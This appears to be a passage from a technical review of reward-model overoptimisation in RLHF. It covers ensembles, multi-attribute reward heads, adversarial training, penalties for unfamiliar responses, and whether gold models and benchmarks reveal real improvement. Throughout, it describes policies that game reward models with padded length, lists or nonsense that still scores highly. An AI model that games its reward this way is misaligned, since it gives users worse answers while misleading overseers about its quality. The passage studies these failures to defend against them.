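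Heads that share a hidden state can still make different mistakes. Suppose the hidden state has only two numbers, and two heads have the weights (1, 2) and (1, −2). If the second number hardly varies in the training data, the heads rank almost every pair of training responses the same way. But if a policy raises only the second number by 1, the first head's score rises by 2 and the second head's score falls by 2. Experiments are needed to find out whether real heads diverge like this on unfamiliar responses.

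### Ensembles of reward models

The closest tested case is an ensemble, a group of reward models that all learn to predict the same preferences. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) repeated Gao and colleagues' design with ensembles of five. The gold model had 7 billion parameters, the proxies between 7 million and 1.3 billion, and the policy 1.4 billion. All five members learned from the same comparisons and differed only in the starting weights of their heads and the order of their training data. In some experiments, the team reversed 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between annotators.

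They combined the five scores in three ways: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a penalty proportional to the variance between members. Suppose the members give one response scores of 2, 2, 2, 2 and 7, and all give another response 2.5. The first response has the higher mean, 3 compared with 2.5, although only one member rates it highly. The second has the higher lowest score, 2.5 compared with 2. If the penalty is half the variance, the second also scores higher on the third method, because the first set's variance of 4 reduces its score to 1, while the second set has no variance and stays at 2.5.

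With 44-million-parameter proxies, the team ran best-of-n up to n = 12,500, about 8.4 nats. Compared with the average single reward model, ensembles improved the final gold score by up to about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones. The gold score fell when the team used the mean with noisy labels, but it did not fall with either kind of label when the team used the lowest score or the variance penalty.

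PPO was harder to control. Without a KL penalty, the two cautious rules reduced overoptimisation but didn't remove it. Adding a small KL penalty of 0.01 stopped it without noticeably lowering the gold score. With a single reward model, the penalty had to be 0.2, and the final gold score was much lower.

During PPO on the mean score with noisy labels, the variance between the five members' scores grew by a factor of about 2.5. The policy was therefore finding responses that some members overrated and others did not. Using the lowest score instead can help in such cases, but Coste and colleagues note that it prevents overoptimisation only as long as at least one member doesn't overrate the response.

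### Errors that every member shares

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested how often that condition fails. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, changing only the random seed between models of the same size. They then fine-tuned each one five times, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. This let them compare ensembles whose members came from one pretrained model with ensembles whose members came from five.

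The reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test pairs. For summaries of Reddit posts, the 3-billion-parameter models had an average accuracy of 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two of them each chose the best of 16 summaries, they chose the same one only 57% of the time if they shared a pretrained model and 40% if they did not. Models from the same pretraining run also scored one another's top choices higher than models from other runs did, which suggests that they shared some mistakes.

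The effect on policies was clearest for the smallest reward models. The table gives the gold scores of dialogue policies trained with PPO. A larger T5 reward model served as the gold model, and both ensembles use the mean of their members' scores.

| KL penalty | Single reward model | Ensemble from one pretrained model | Ensemble from five pretrained models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
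| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

As the penalty weakened, the single model's gold score collapsed. The score also fell for the ensemble from one pretrained model, but less for the more varied ensemble. With 3-billion-parameter members, both ensembles kept improving as the penalty was lowered to 0.01. However, the gold model was trained on the same preference data as the members and may have shared their errors. A separate evaluation using the language model PaLM 2 showed more reward hacking.

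Eisenstein and colleagues found that lists made up about 8% of the responses in the dialogue data, but about half of the policy's answers after training with the varied ensemble. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length, as did the passages they copied from the original. When the reward measured only whether a news summary was factually consistent with the article, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. The ensemble's members largely agreed in scoring these changes higher, so a cautious rule had little disagreement to penalise.

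The summaries are an example of how such an error can arise. In the training data, people preferred slightly longer summaries, and every member extended this pattern to the much longer summaries that the policy later wrote. Changing the random seed does not correct a pattern in the data.

### From ensembles to attributes

Attribute scores could be more robust than an ensemble because errors in different attributes can pull a policy in opposite directions. Members of an ensemble all predict the same thing, so a pattern that misleads one is likely to mislead the others. In the experiments with T5, training for factual consistency made summaries too short, while training for overall quality made them too long. A policy that needed high scores on both might not have benefited from either shortcut. The team used different datasets for the two rewards and never combined the rewards, but the result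 fits Wu and colleagues' finding that removing the relevance reward led a policy to copy long passages.

The same difference makes disagreement between attributes harder to use as a warning of error. If two members of an ensemble disagree, at least one is wrong, but a high correctness score and a low verbosity score may both be right. The rules that worked for Coste's ensembles, taking the lowest score or subtracting the variance, therefore don't transfer directly to attributes. The correct answer "No" to the question about the song has attribute ratings of 4, 4, 4, 0 and 0, so the first rule would give it zero and the second would also penalise it.

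Attribute heads also usually share more than ensemble members do, because they all sit on the same network. *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (Gleave and Irving, 2022) gave an early reason to worry about this sharing. Its ensemble members came from one language model and differed in the starting weights of the final layer. How much the members disagreed was only weakly related to how wrong they were, and Gleave and Irving suspected that the common starting point had made them too similar.

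In a later experiment with more encouraging results, *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) put three heads on one 1.3-billion-parameter backbone, trained all of them on preferences and used the lowest score as the reward. Under PPO, the gold score rose and then fell with a single-score model. With the three heads, it fell much less and reached levels similar to those from three separate reward models. A shared backbone therefore doesn't always remove the benefit of several scores. However, according to *UMM-RM* (2025), an earlier comparison found that ensemble members with their own small adapters (extra trainable weights inside the network) resisted reward hacking better than members that differed only in their heads.

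Two heads can give the same ordinary response very different scores and still agree on which response is better, because Bradley–Terry scores have no natural zero. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trained ten heads on a frozen 2-billion-parameter model and found that their scores for the same response had an average variance above 4, but that variance alone doesn't show that the heads rank responses differently.

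### Poor responses that strong reward models score highly

In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025), Bukharin, Qian and colleagues looked for such mistakes in three of the strongest reward models of the time. Two were single-score models: a 27-billion-parameter model from Skywork and the 70-billion-parameter model that NVIDIA trained on the HelpSteer2 preferences. The third, NVIDIA's Nemotron-4 340B, combines attribute scores with fixed weights.

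The team trained a policy to find responses that one reward model scored highly and another scored poorly. Four people then compared these responses with ordinary ones. The table gives the share of pairs in which the people preferred the response that the reward model had scored lower. For comparison, it includes a policy that the team simply trained for three times the optimal time.

| Reward model | Scores | Search for failures | Ordinary overtraining |
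|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 27B | One | 100% | 20% |
| Llama 3.1 Nemotron 70B | One | 83% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4 340B | Several attributes | 79% | 18% |

The attribute model did not clearly differ from the others. Each figure comes from about 50 pairs, which gives standard errors of 5 to 6 points for both NVIDIA models, so 79% and 83% are indistinguishable. The models also differ in size and training data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of attributes. It does show that a very large reward model trained on several attributes can still prefer plainly worse responses.

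Nemotron-4 340B gave unexpectedly high scores to responses without punctuation, which a coherence score should catch. The coherence score may also have been too high, or it may have fallen while another attribute made up for it. Under the weights HelpSteer2 published for this model, an increase of 0.62 points in correctness offsets a full point of lost coherence. Bukharin and colleagues report no scores for individual attributes, so we can't tell from their results whether the attributes shared the mistake or the aggregation was at fault.

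The three models had different weaknesses. Skywork's model rewarded responses that repeated the prompt, and the 70B model gave high scores to long answers with nonsense in the middle. The two NVIDIA models did not overrate the same responses. This is partly a result of how the team searched for the 340B model's failures, which was to look for responses that the 70B model scored low. The search for the 70B model's failures used a different comparison model, so the 340B model's scores on those responses are better evidence that the two models make different mistakes. Still, the team acknowledges that a search for disagreement cannot find responses that both models overrate.

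Next, the team tested whether training on such failures makes a reward model more robust. They marked about 1,000 of the poor responses as worse than ordinary responses, added them to the preference data, and trained new 8-billion-parameter single-score models. After two rounds, the search no longer succeeded. Policies trained on the new models kept improving on their starting point for two to three times as many steps as policies trained on a conventional reward model.

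The policies' best quality rose only slightly, so the main gain was stability. RewardBench accuracy hardly changed, from 83.3% to 84.0%. Using more than about 1,000 of these responses made the final policy worse, which the team attributes to their lack of variety. The procedure also took three times as much computing as the usual training. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found a comparable limit when repeating the whole cycle of reward modelling and policy training. Overoptimisation shrank from round to round, but the improvement began to level off after three rounds.

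No one in these experiments retrained an attribute model. Doing so would also require more detailed labels, because a preference label shows only that a response is worse, not whether a response without punctuation is incorrect, incoherent or both.

### Penalising unfamiliar responses

Disagreement among the members of an ensemble can reveal a mistake, but it is an unreliable sign on ordinary responses. Bukharin and colleagues found that the disagreement between two reward models had a correlation of −0.05 with the gold score on ordinary responses and −0.70 on the unusual ones their search had produced. If every score is wrong in the same way, the members may not disagree.

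Another approach is to lower the score of any response that looks unlike the usual ones. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, do this for best-of-n. They train a small network to predict the hidden state that a reward model computes partway through reading a response, using only ordinary responses from the policy. On familiar text, the prediction is accurate. On unusual text, it tends to be further off, and the error becomes a penalty:

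adjusted score = reward − λ · (prediction error)²

They sampled up to 512 answers per question from Llama 3.2 3B and chose among them with a public reward model from Open Assistant. They could measure accuracy directly because the questions had known answers. The first figure in each cell is the highest accuracy at any number of sampled answers n, and the second is the accuracy at n = 512.

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
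|---|---|---|---|
| Reward alone | 79.3%, 71.5% | 11.5%, 8.5% | 17.3%, 1.7% |
| Reward with penalty | 82.6%, 81.1% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3%, 80.3% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

The penalty prevented most of the decline on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that also supplied the prompts for training the small network. On the other two sets, which were harder and less familiar, choosing the most familiar answer and ignoring the reward model worked best. Using the reward model made the results worse on those questions, and the penalty only limited the harm.

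Part of the gain may come from formatting. In the example Yu and colleagues use to explain their method, the answer that loses its high rank is wrong but also doesn't follow the required format. The method could also penalize a good answer for being unfamiliar, and it would not penalize a false answer written in familiar prose.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, give a mathematical reason for this kind of caution. In their setting, a proxy has correlation r with true quality on the starting policy's behaviour. They prove that the gain in true quality is at least

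r · p − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − p²)

where p is the gain in the proxy score, and both gains are in standard deviations. The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures how far the policy has moved. It equals n²/(2n − 1) − 1 for best-of-n on a single prompt, if no two responses tie. With normally distributed proxy scores and r = 0.9, best-of-16 has a guaranteed gain of 0.7 standard deviations. For best-of-400, the bound is a loss of 3.3.

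The actual result may be much less bad than that, but a correlation of 0.9 on ordinary responses can't rule it out. The theorem also applies to a weighted sum of attribute scores, so high accuracy on annotated data gives little protection once the policy has moved far enough.

All the heads of a multi-attribute model take the same hidden state as input, so a single familiarity penalty could cover a mistake that they share. Yu and colleagues didn't test this, and they studied only best-of-n, which doesn't change the policy. A policy in training could also learn to write poor responses that receive a low penalty.

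### The missing measurement

No study reviewed here measures how strongly the errors of attribute heads correlate on responses from a policy optimised against them. *Helping or Herding?* comes closest. Every 2,000 steps during PPO, it sampled five summaries of each post and compared how pairs of reward models ranked them. Agreement fell during training, most of all with weak KL penalties and between models from different pretraining runs.

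This suggests that optimisation makes reward models disagree more, but comparing rankings can miss an error the models share. If all five summaries are far too long, two reward models can overrate them all and still rank them differently. The models tested also predicted the same preferences rather than different attributes.

Attribute scores alone also can't show whether the heads make the same mistakes. ArmoRM's scores rose together in Yuan and colleagues' experiment, but that may be because its heads shared a mistake. A head's error is the difference between its score and a trustworthy rating of the same attribute, so measuring it requires people to rate the optimised responses on each attribute.

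A decisive experiment would collect those ratings for responses from a policy trained on attribute scores, at several levels of KL divergence. Suppose that at some point in training, each of five heads overrates 30% of the responses. If their errors were independent, all five would overrate the same response about 2 times in 1,000. If people found 200 such responses in 1,000, the attributes would offer little more protection than a single score, however the developer combined them. If they found close to 2, the heads would be making mostly separate mistakes, and a rule that requires a good score on each quality attribute could catch most of them. The experiment would also include a second reward model with the same backbone and five heads that all predict helpfulness. If those heads shared errors much more often than the attribute heads did, the difference would come from the attributes rather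 than from having five scores.

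## Do gold scores and benchmarks show that a policy has improved?

Researchers seldom ask people to rate an optimised policy's responses, because doing so throughout training costs too much. Most claims about robustness rest on a gold reward model, a language model that compares answers, or the reward model's accuracy on a benchmark. Benchmark accuracy is the least direct evidence, because measuring it does not involve a policy. Gold models and language-model judges score the policy's responses, but they can have the same faults as the reward model being tested.

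### Does accuracy predict the result of training?

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained ten reward models from Llama 3 8B Instruct, reversing a different share of the preference labels for each. Every model took a turn as the gold model while the other nine served as proxies, which gave 90 pairs. For each pair, they measured how much of the possible improvement the proxy delivered:

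(gold score after training on the proxy − gold score before) / (gold score after training on the gold model − gold score before)

If the gold score starts at 1 and rises to 3 when the policy trains on the gold model, but to 2 when it trains on the proxy, the result is 0.5.

The rank correlation between this measure and a proxy's accuracy on RewardBench was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO without a KL penalty. Accuracy is informative, but proxies with similar accuracy could produce quite different policies. Testing the proxy on the same subject as the policy didn't help under PPO. Accuracy on mathematics questions correlated with the policy's mathematics results at 0.61 under best-of-n, but at only 0.15 under PPO.

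Accuracy was also a poor guide to overoptimisation. If a proxy's only fault were independent, normally distributed noise, the gold score would never fall, and accuracy would determine how much of any gain in proxy score was real. For a proxy that ranked 75% of response pairs correctly, half the gain would be real. Wen and colleagues found pairs of proxy and gold models that departed from this pattern. Under best-of-n, gold scores hardly fell when the gold model was trained on unaltered labels, but they fell for nearly every proxy when it was trained with 15% of labels reversed, even for proxies about as accurate as those in the first comparison. A few extra points on RewardBench, such as those SMORM gained, are therefore weak evidence that a reward model resists hacking.

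All ten models shared a base model and a set of responses, and differed mainly in label noise. Real proxies differ from people's judgments in more systematic ways, which this experiment could not reproduce.

### Why an accurate reward model can teach slowly

Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but the distances between them also affect a policy trained by reinforcement learning. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measures these distances by reward variance, the average squared gap between a response's score and the policy's average score.

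Suppose a policy gives three responses to a prompt, one good, one fair and one poor, each a third of the time. Reward model A ranks them perfectly but gives them almost the same score. Reward model B scores the poor response above the fair one, so it ranks only two of the three pairs correctly.

| Response | Gold score | Score from A | Score from B | Probability after a step on A | Probability after a step on B |
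|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 34.5% | 44.8% |
| Fair | 0 | 0 | −1 | 33.3% | 23.0% |
| Poor | −1 | −0.1 | 0 | 32.2% | 32.1% |

The policy assigns each response a number called a logit, and a higher logit means a higher probability. A training step of size 1 changes each logit by the response's probability times the gap between its score and the average score. This raises the good response's logit by 0.033 with A and by 0.33 with B. The average gold score rises from 0 to 0.02 with A and to 0.13 with B, so one step with the less accurate model improves it about six times as much.

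Multiplying A's scores by ten would make A the better teacher. Dividing by the group's standard deviation, as GRPO does, has a similar effect but also enlarges noise. Razin and colleagues put all their reward models on a common scale, so that a difference in units could not explain their results. They also prove a lower bound on the time a policy needs to gain a given amount of reward. The bound is proportional to variance^(−1/3), so a thousandfold drop in variance makes it ten times longer.

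In their main experiment, they trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy with RLOO, which compares each response's reward with the average reward of the other responses to the same prompt. ArmoRM was the gold model. One proxy was a copy of ArmoRM altered to rank every pair the same way but give scores that were closer together. Training on it raised the gold score more slowly than training on proxies that ranked only about 60 to 66% of the policy's own responses correctly. Across the reward models, the gain in gold score after one pass through the data had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. The second correlation is negative partly because the models included the altered copy, which was built to be accurate but slow to raise the gold score. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation with the gain, at 0.94.

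These results concern speed more than robustness. With longer training, gold scores under the proxies levelled off sooner than under ArmoRM, and could fall. More accurate reward models usually reached a given gold score at a lower KL divergence. A reward model whose scores vary little might look robust at a given training step because it has barely moved the policy. This could distort a comparison between attribute scores, which regression ties to a rating scale, and preference scores, which have no fixed range.

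Razin and colleagues suggest that combining reward models could speed up training, since one model may separate responses that another scores alike. Combining attribute scores might help in the same way, which would be a reason to use several even if they did nothing to prevent reward hacking.

### Different results for best-of-n and PPO

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to RewardBench with 1,865 prompts, most of them new. For most prompts, the reward model must pick the one correct response out of four, so guessing scores 25%. Malik and colleagues also had 113 reward models choose among 16 answers to each question in seven sets of tasks. The models' benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the answers they chose.

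They then used 17 reward models to train a policy with PPO. The policy was Tulu 3 8B, the Allen Institute for AI's fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B. It averaged 54.1 on nine tests before PPO. The table shows five of the 17 reward models.

| Reward model's starting point and data | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-n | Policy after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Skywork and Tulu preferences | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
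| Tulu 3 8B, Skywork and Tulu preferences | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B, Skywork preferences | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Tulu 3 8B, Tulu preferences | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tulu 3 8B, reversed Tulu preferences | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |

Of the 17 reward models, the one with the highest benchmark score was also the best at choosing finished answers, but training on it barely improved the policy. Training on another that scored 23 points lower on the benchmark raised the policy's average by six points. In the published figures, the correlation between benchmark score and PPO result is about 0.72 across all 17 models, but about −0.72 without the three trained on reversed labels. The decision to separate those three was made after seeing the results, and the negative correlation comes mainly from five models that suited the policy badly. Still, the comparison shows that the benchmark can identify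 very bad reward models without being able to rank the good ones.

Three of those five started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct instead of a Tulu model. Llama Instruct and Tulu share the same pretrained network, so the mismatch came only from later fine-tuning. The other two learned preferences only on Skywork's prompts, while the policy trained on Tulu's. Malik and colleagues also found that reward models slightly favour text from their own base model, though they don't show that this caused the poor PPO results.

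Best-of-n results are easier to predict than PPO results because best-of-n uses a reward model much as a benchmark does, to rank finished responses from a fixed policy. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-n. PPO changes the policy and therefore the responses that the reward model scores.

The PPO figures are for the best checkpoint across several settings, so they show how good a policy each reward model can produce, but not whether or how soon that policy declines with further optimization.

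### Newer attempts at prediction

A better measure might ignore errors that do no harm. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that training usually makes a response less likely if its score is below the policy's average, so ranking it too high among other low-scoring responses matters little. Some errors can even help when a policy often writes a mediocre response and rarely an excellent one. Scoring the mediocre response accurately can keep the policy writing it for a long time, whereas scoring it too low pushes the policy towards the excellent one.

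Researchers adjusted the measure of reward-model accuracy so that it did not count a wrong ranking as an error if every rejected response scored below the policy's average. They then trained four policies with 13 reward models, three times each. The adjusted measure usually predicted the gain in gold score better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlations stayed below 0.4 and were sometimes negative. The trends were similar with another gold model and with a GPT model as judge.

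Shang and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter policy to satisfy two formatting constraints, giving half a point for each. When the policy already met one constraint much more often than the other, it sometimes learned only the easier one, and rewarding only responses that met both sometimes worked better. In other cases, the policy learned both constraints from half points but not from the all-or-nothing reward. Whether adding scores does harm therefore depends partly on what the policy can already do.

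*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examined the reasons behind correct rankings in generative reward models, which write an explanation before choosing a response. Two such models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, scored 87.9% and 88.5% on RewardBench 2 and were also close on two other benchmarks. When each was used to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy, the reward rose in both runs. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

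On one benchmark, RRM-32B gave an unsound reason for 59% of its correct choices, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B. An unsound reason might be preferring a sympathetic reply because it contains a bulleted list. A comparison of two models can't establish that unsound reasons caused the collapse. The measurement also relies on another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, which both wrote the reference explanations and judged whether the models' reasons matched them. The idea is still relevant to attribute scores, which a developer can use to check whether a correct answer won on correctness or on style.

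Average accuracy may be the wrong summary of a reward model, because optimisation pushes the policy towards the model's worst mistakes. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) cites evidence that pessimistic evaluations predict policy quality better than averages do.

### What a gold model can miss

A gold model can reveal a proxy's error only if it doesn't make the same error. Suppose both models add half a point to a score for every extra 100 words, and a policy's answers grow by 200 words while their true quality drops by 0.6 points. The gold score rises by 0.4, so the policy appears to have improved.

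A falling gold score is therefore better evidence than a rising one. If the proxy score rises while the gold score falls, the two models' scores conflict on the new responses, and at least one model must be wrong. If both scores rise, the policy may have improved, or it may be exploiting an error that both models share.

A gold model and the reward model used for training are likely to share errors if they started from the same base model or learned from the same responses or raters. All three were the same in Wen and colleagues' experiments, apart from the reversed labels. Razin and colleagues and Shang and colleagues both used ArmoRM, which was trained on HelpSteer and UltraFeedback ratings, as their main gold model. Its scores would be poor evidence of whether training on UltraFeedback's attributes makes a reward model more robust, because they would tend to repeat the errors in those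 ratings.

Human labels don't remove the problem entirely. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that reward models learn from human approval and researchers also use it to evaluate them, so failures in training and evaluation will be correlated. If annotators can't spot a confident falsehood when they label the training data, similar annotators probably won't spot it in the policy's answers either.

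### How a judge can reward length

Language-model judges are inexpensive and can compare two policies directly, but a preference for long answers can produce a large win rate by itself. Suppose that each extra 100 words adds 0.5 to the log-odds that a judge prefers an answer. A policy whose answers are 200 words longer but no better would then have odds of e to 1 and win 73% of comparisons. SMORM's unadjusted win rate against an ordinary reward model is slightly higher, at 75.7%.

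Length bias in a judge is harder to avoid with multi-attribute rewards, because many of them are designed to change answer length. A judge that favours long answers will undervalue a policy trained with a verbosity penalty and overvalue one trained on a plain mean of attribute scores that includes verbosity. Comparing answers of equal length, as in ODIN, removes most of this bias, but not a preference for lists, headings or a confident tone.

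Answers to questions with checkable solutions can be scored without relying on a judge's taste. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested reward models on pairs of correct and incorrect answers written by the same language model. A baseline that used only verbosity was right 46% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. ArmoRM and NVIDIA's 340-billion-parameter attribute model were both right 61% of the time, the same as Skywork's 8-billion-parameter single-score model, and the best reward model reached 69%. Such questions can't show whether advice is useful or a story is well written.

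### What people have judged

Frick and colleagues also ran a rare large-scale test with people. They trained one language model with several reward models and put the resulting policies on Chatbot Arena, where visitors vote between two anonymous answers. Among the strongest reward models, higher RewardBench scores were associated with less popular policies. The votes reflect real use, but style can sway visitors, and they may not check facts.

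Wu and colleagues, the ODIN team and the HelpSteer team provide the human evidence on policies trained with attributes, from much smaller studies. All three studies compared finished policies, so they can't show whether attributes delay the point at which further training makes answers worse.

### What a convincing test needs

The reward models must differ only in what they learn from the data. One should be trained on attribute ratings alone, one on preferences alone and one on both, all with the same responses and base model. The SMORM policy experiments had no attribute-only condition. The base model should also suit the policy, because a mismatch mattered a lot in Malik and colleagues' PPO runs.

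The prompts should come from a source that was not used to train either the reward models or the judges. Otherwise, the test measures robustness only where the reward models are most reliable.

Researchers should measure quality at several levels of KL divergence, with the same training algorithm, and continue training well past the peak in gold score. Comparing policies after an equal number of steps would favour a reward model from which the policy learns slowly, and reporting only the best checkpoint would hide the decline that the test is meant to detect.

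Each condition needs several runs, with both the reward model and the policy trained again. In Malik and colleagues' PPO experiments, nine reward models that suited the policy all led to average scores between 59.5 and 60.7, so a half-point difference between two single runs is weak evidence of improvement. Eisenstein and colleagues found that changing only a reward model's random seed can also affect the results.

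At least two gold models should score the responses, and their base models and training data should differ from each other's and from those of the reward models under test. People should then check a sample by comparing responses matched for length. If one policy's true win rate over another is 55%, about 800 comparisons give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Comparing each pair of the three policies at three levels of KL divergence would take about 7,200 comparisons, with the repeated runs pooled. HelpSteer2's annotators rated more than 21,000 responses at least three times each, so these comparisons would take much less annotation work than collecting the attribute ratings did.
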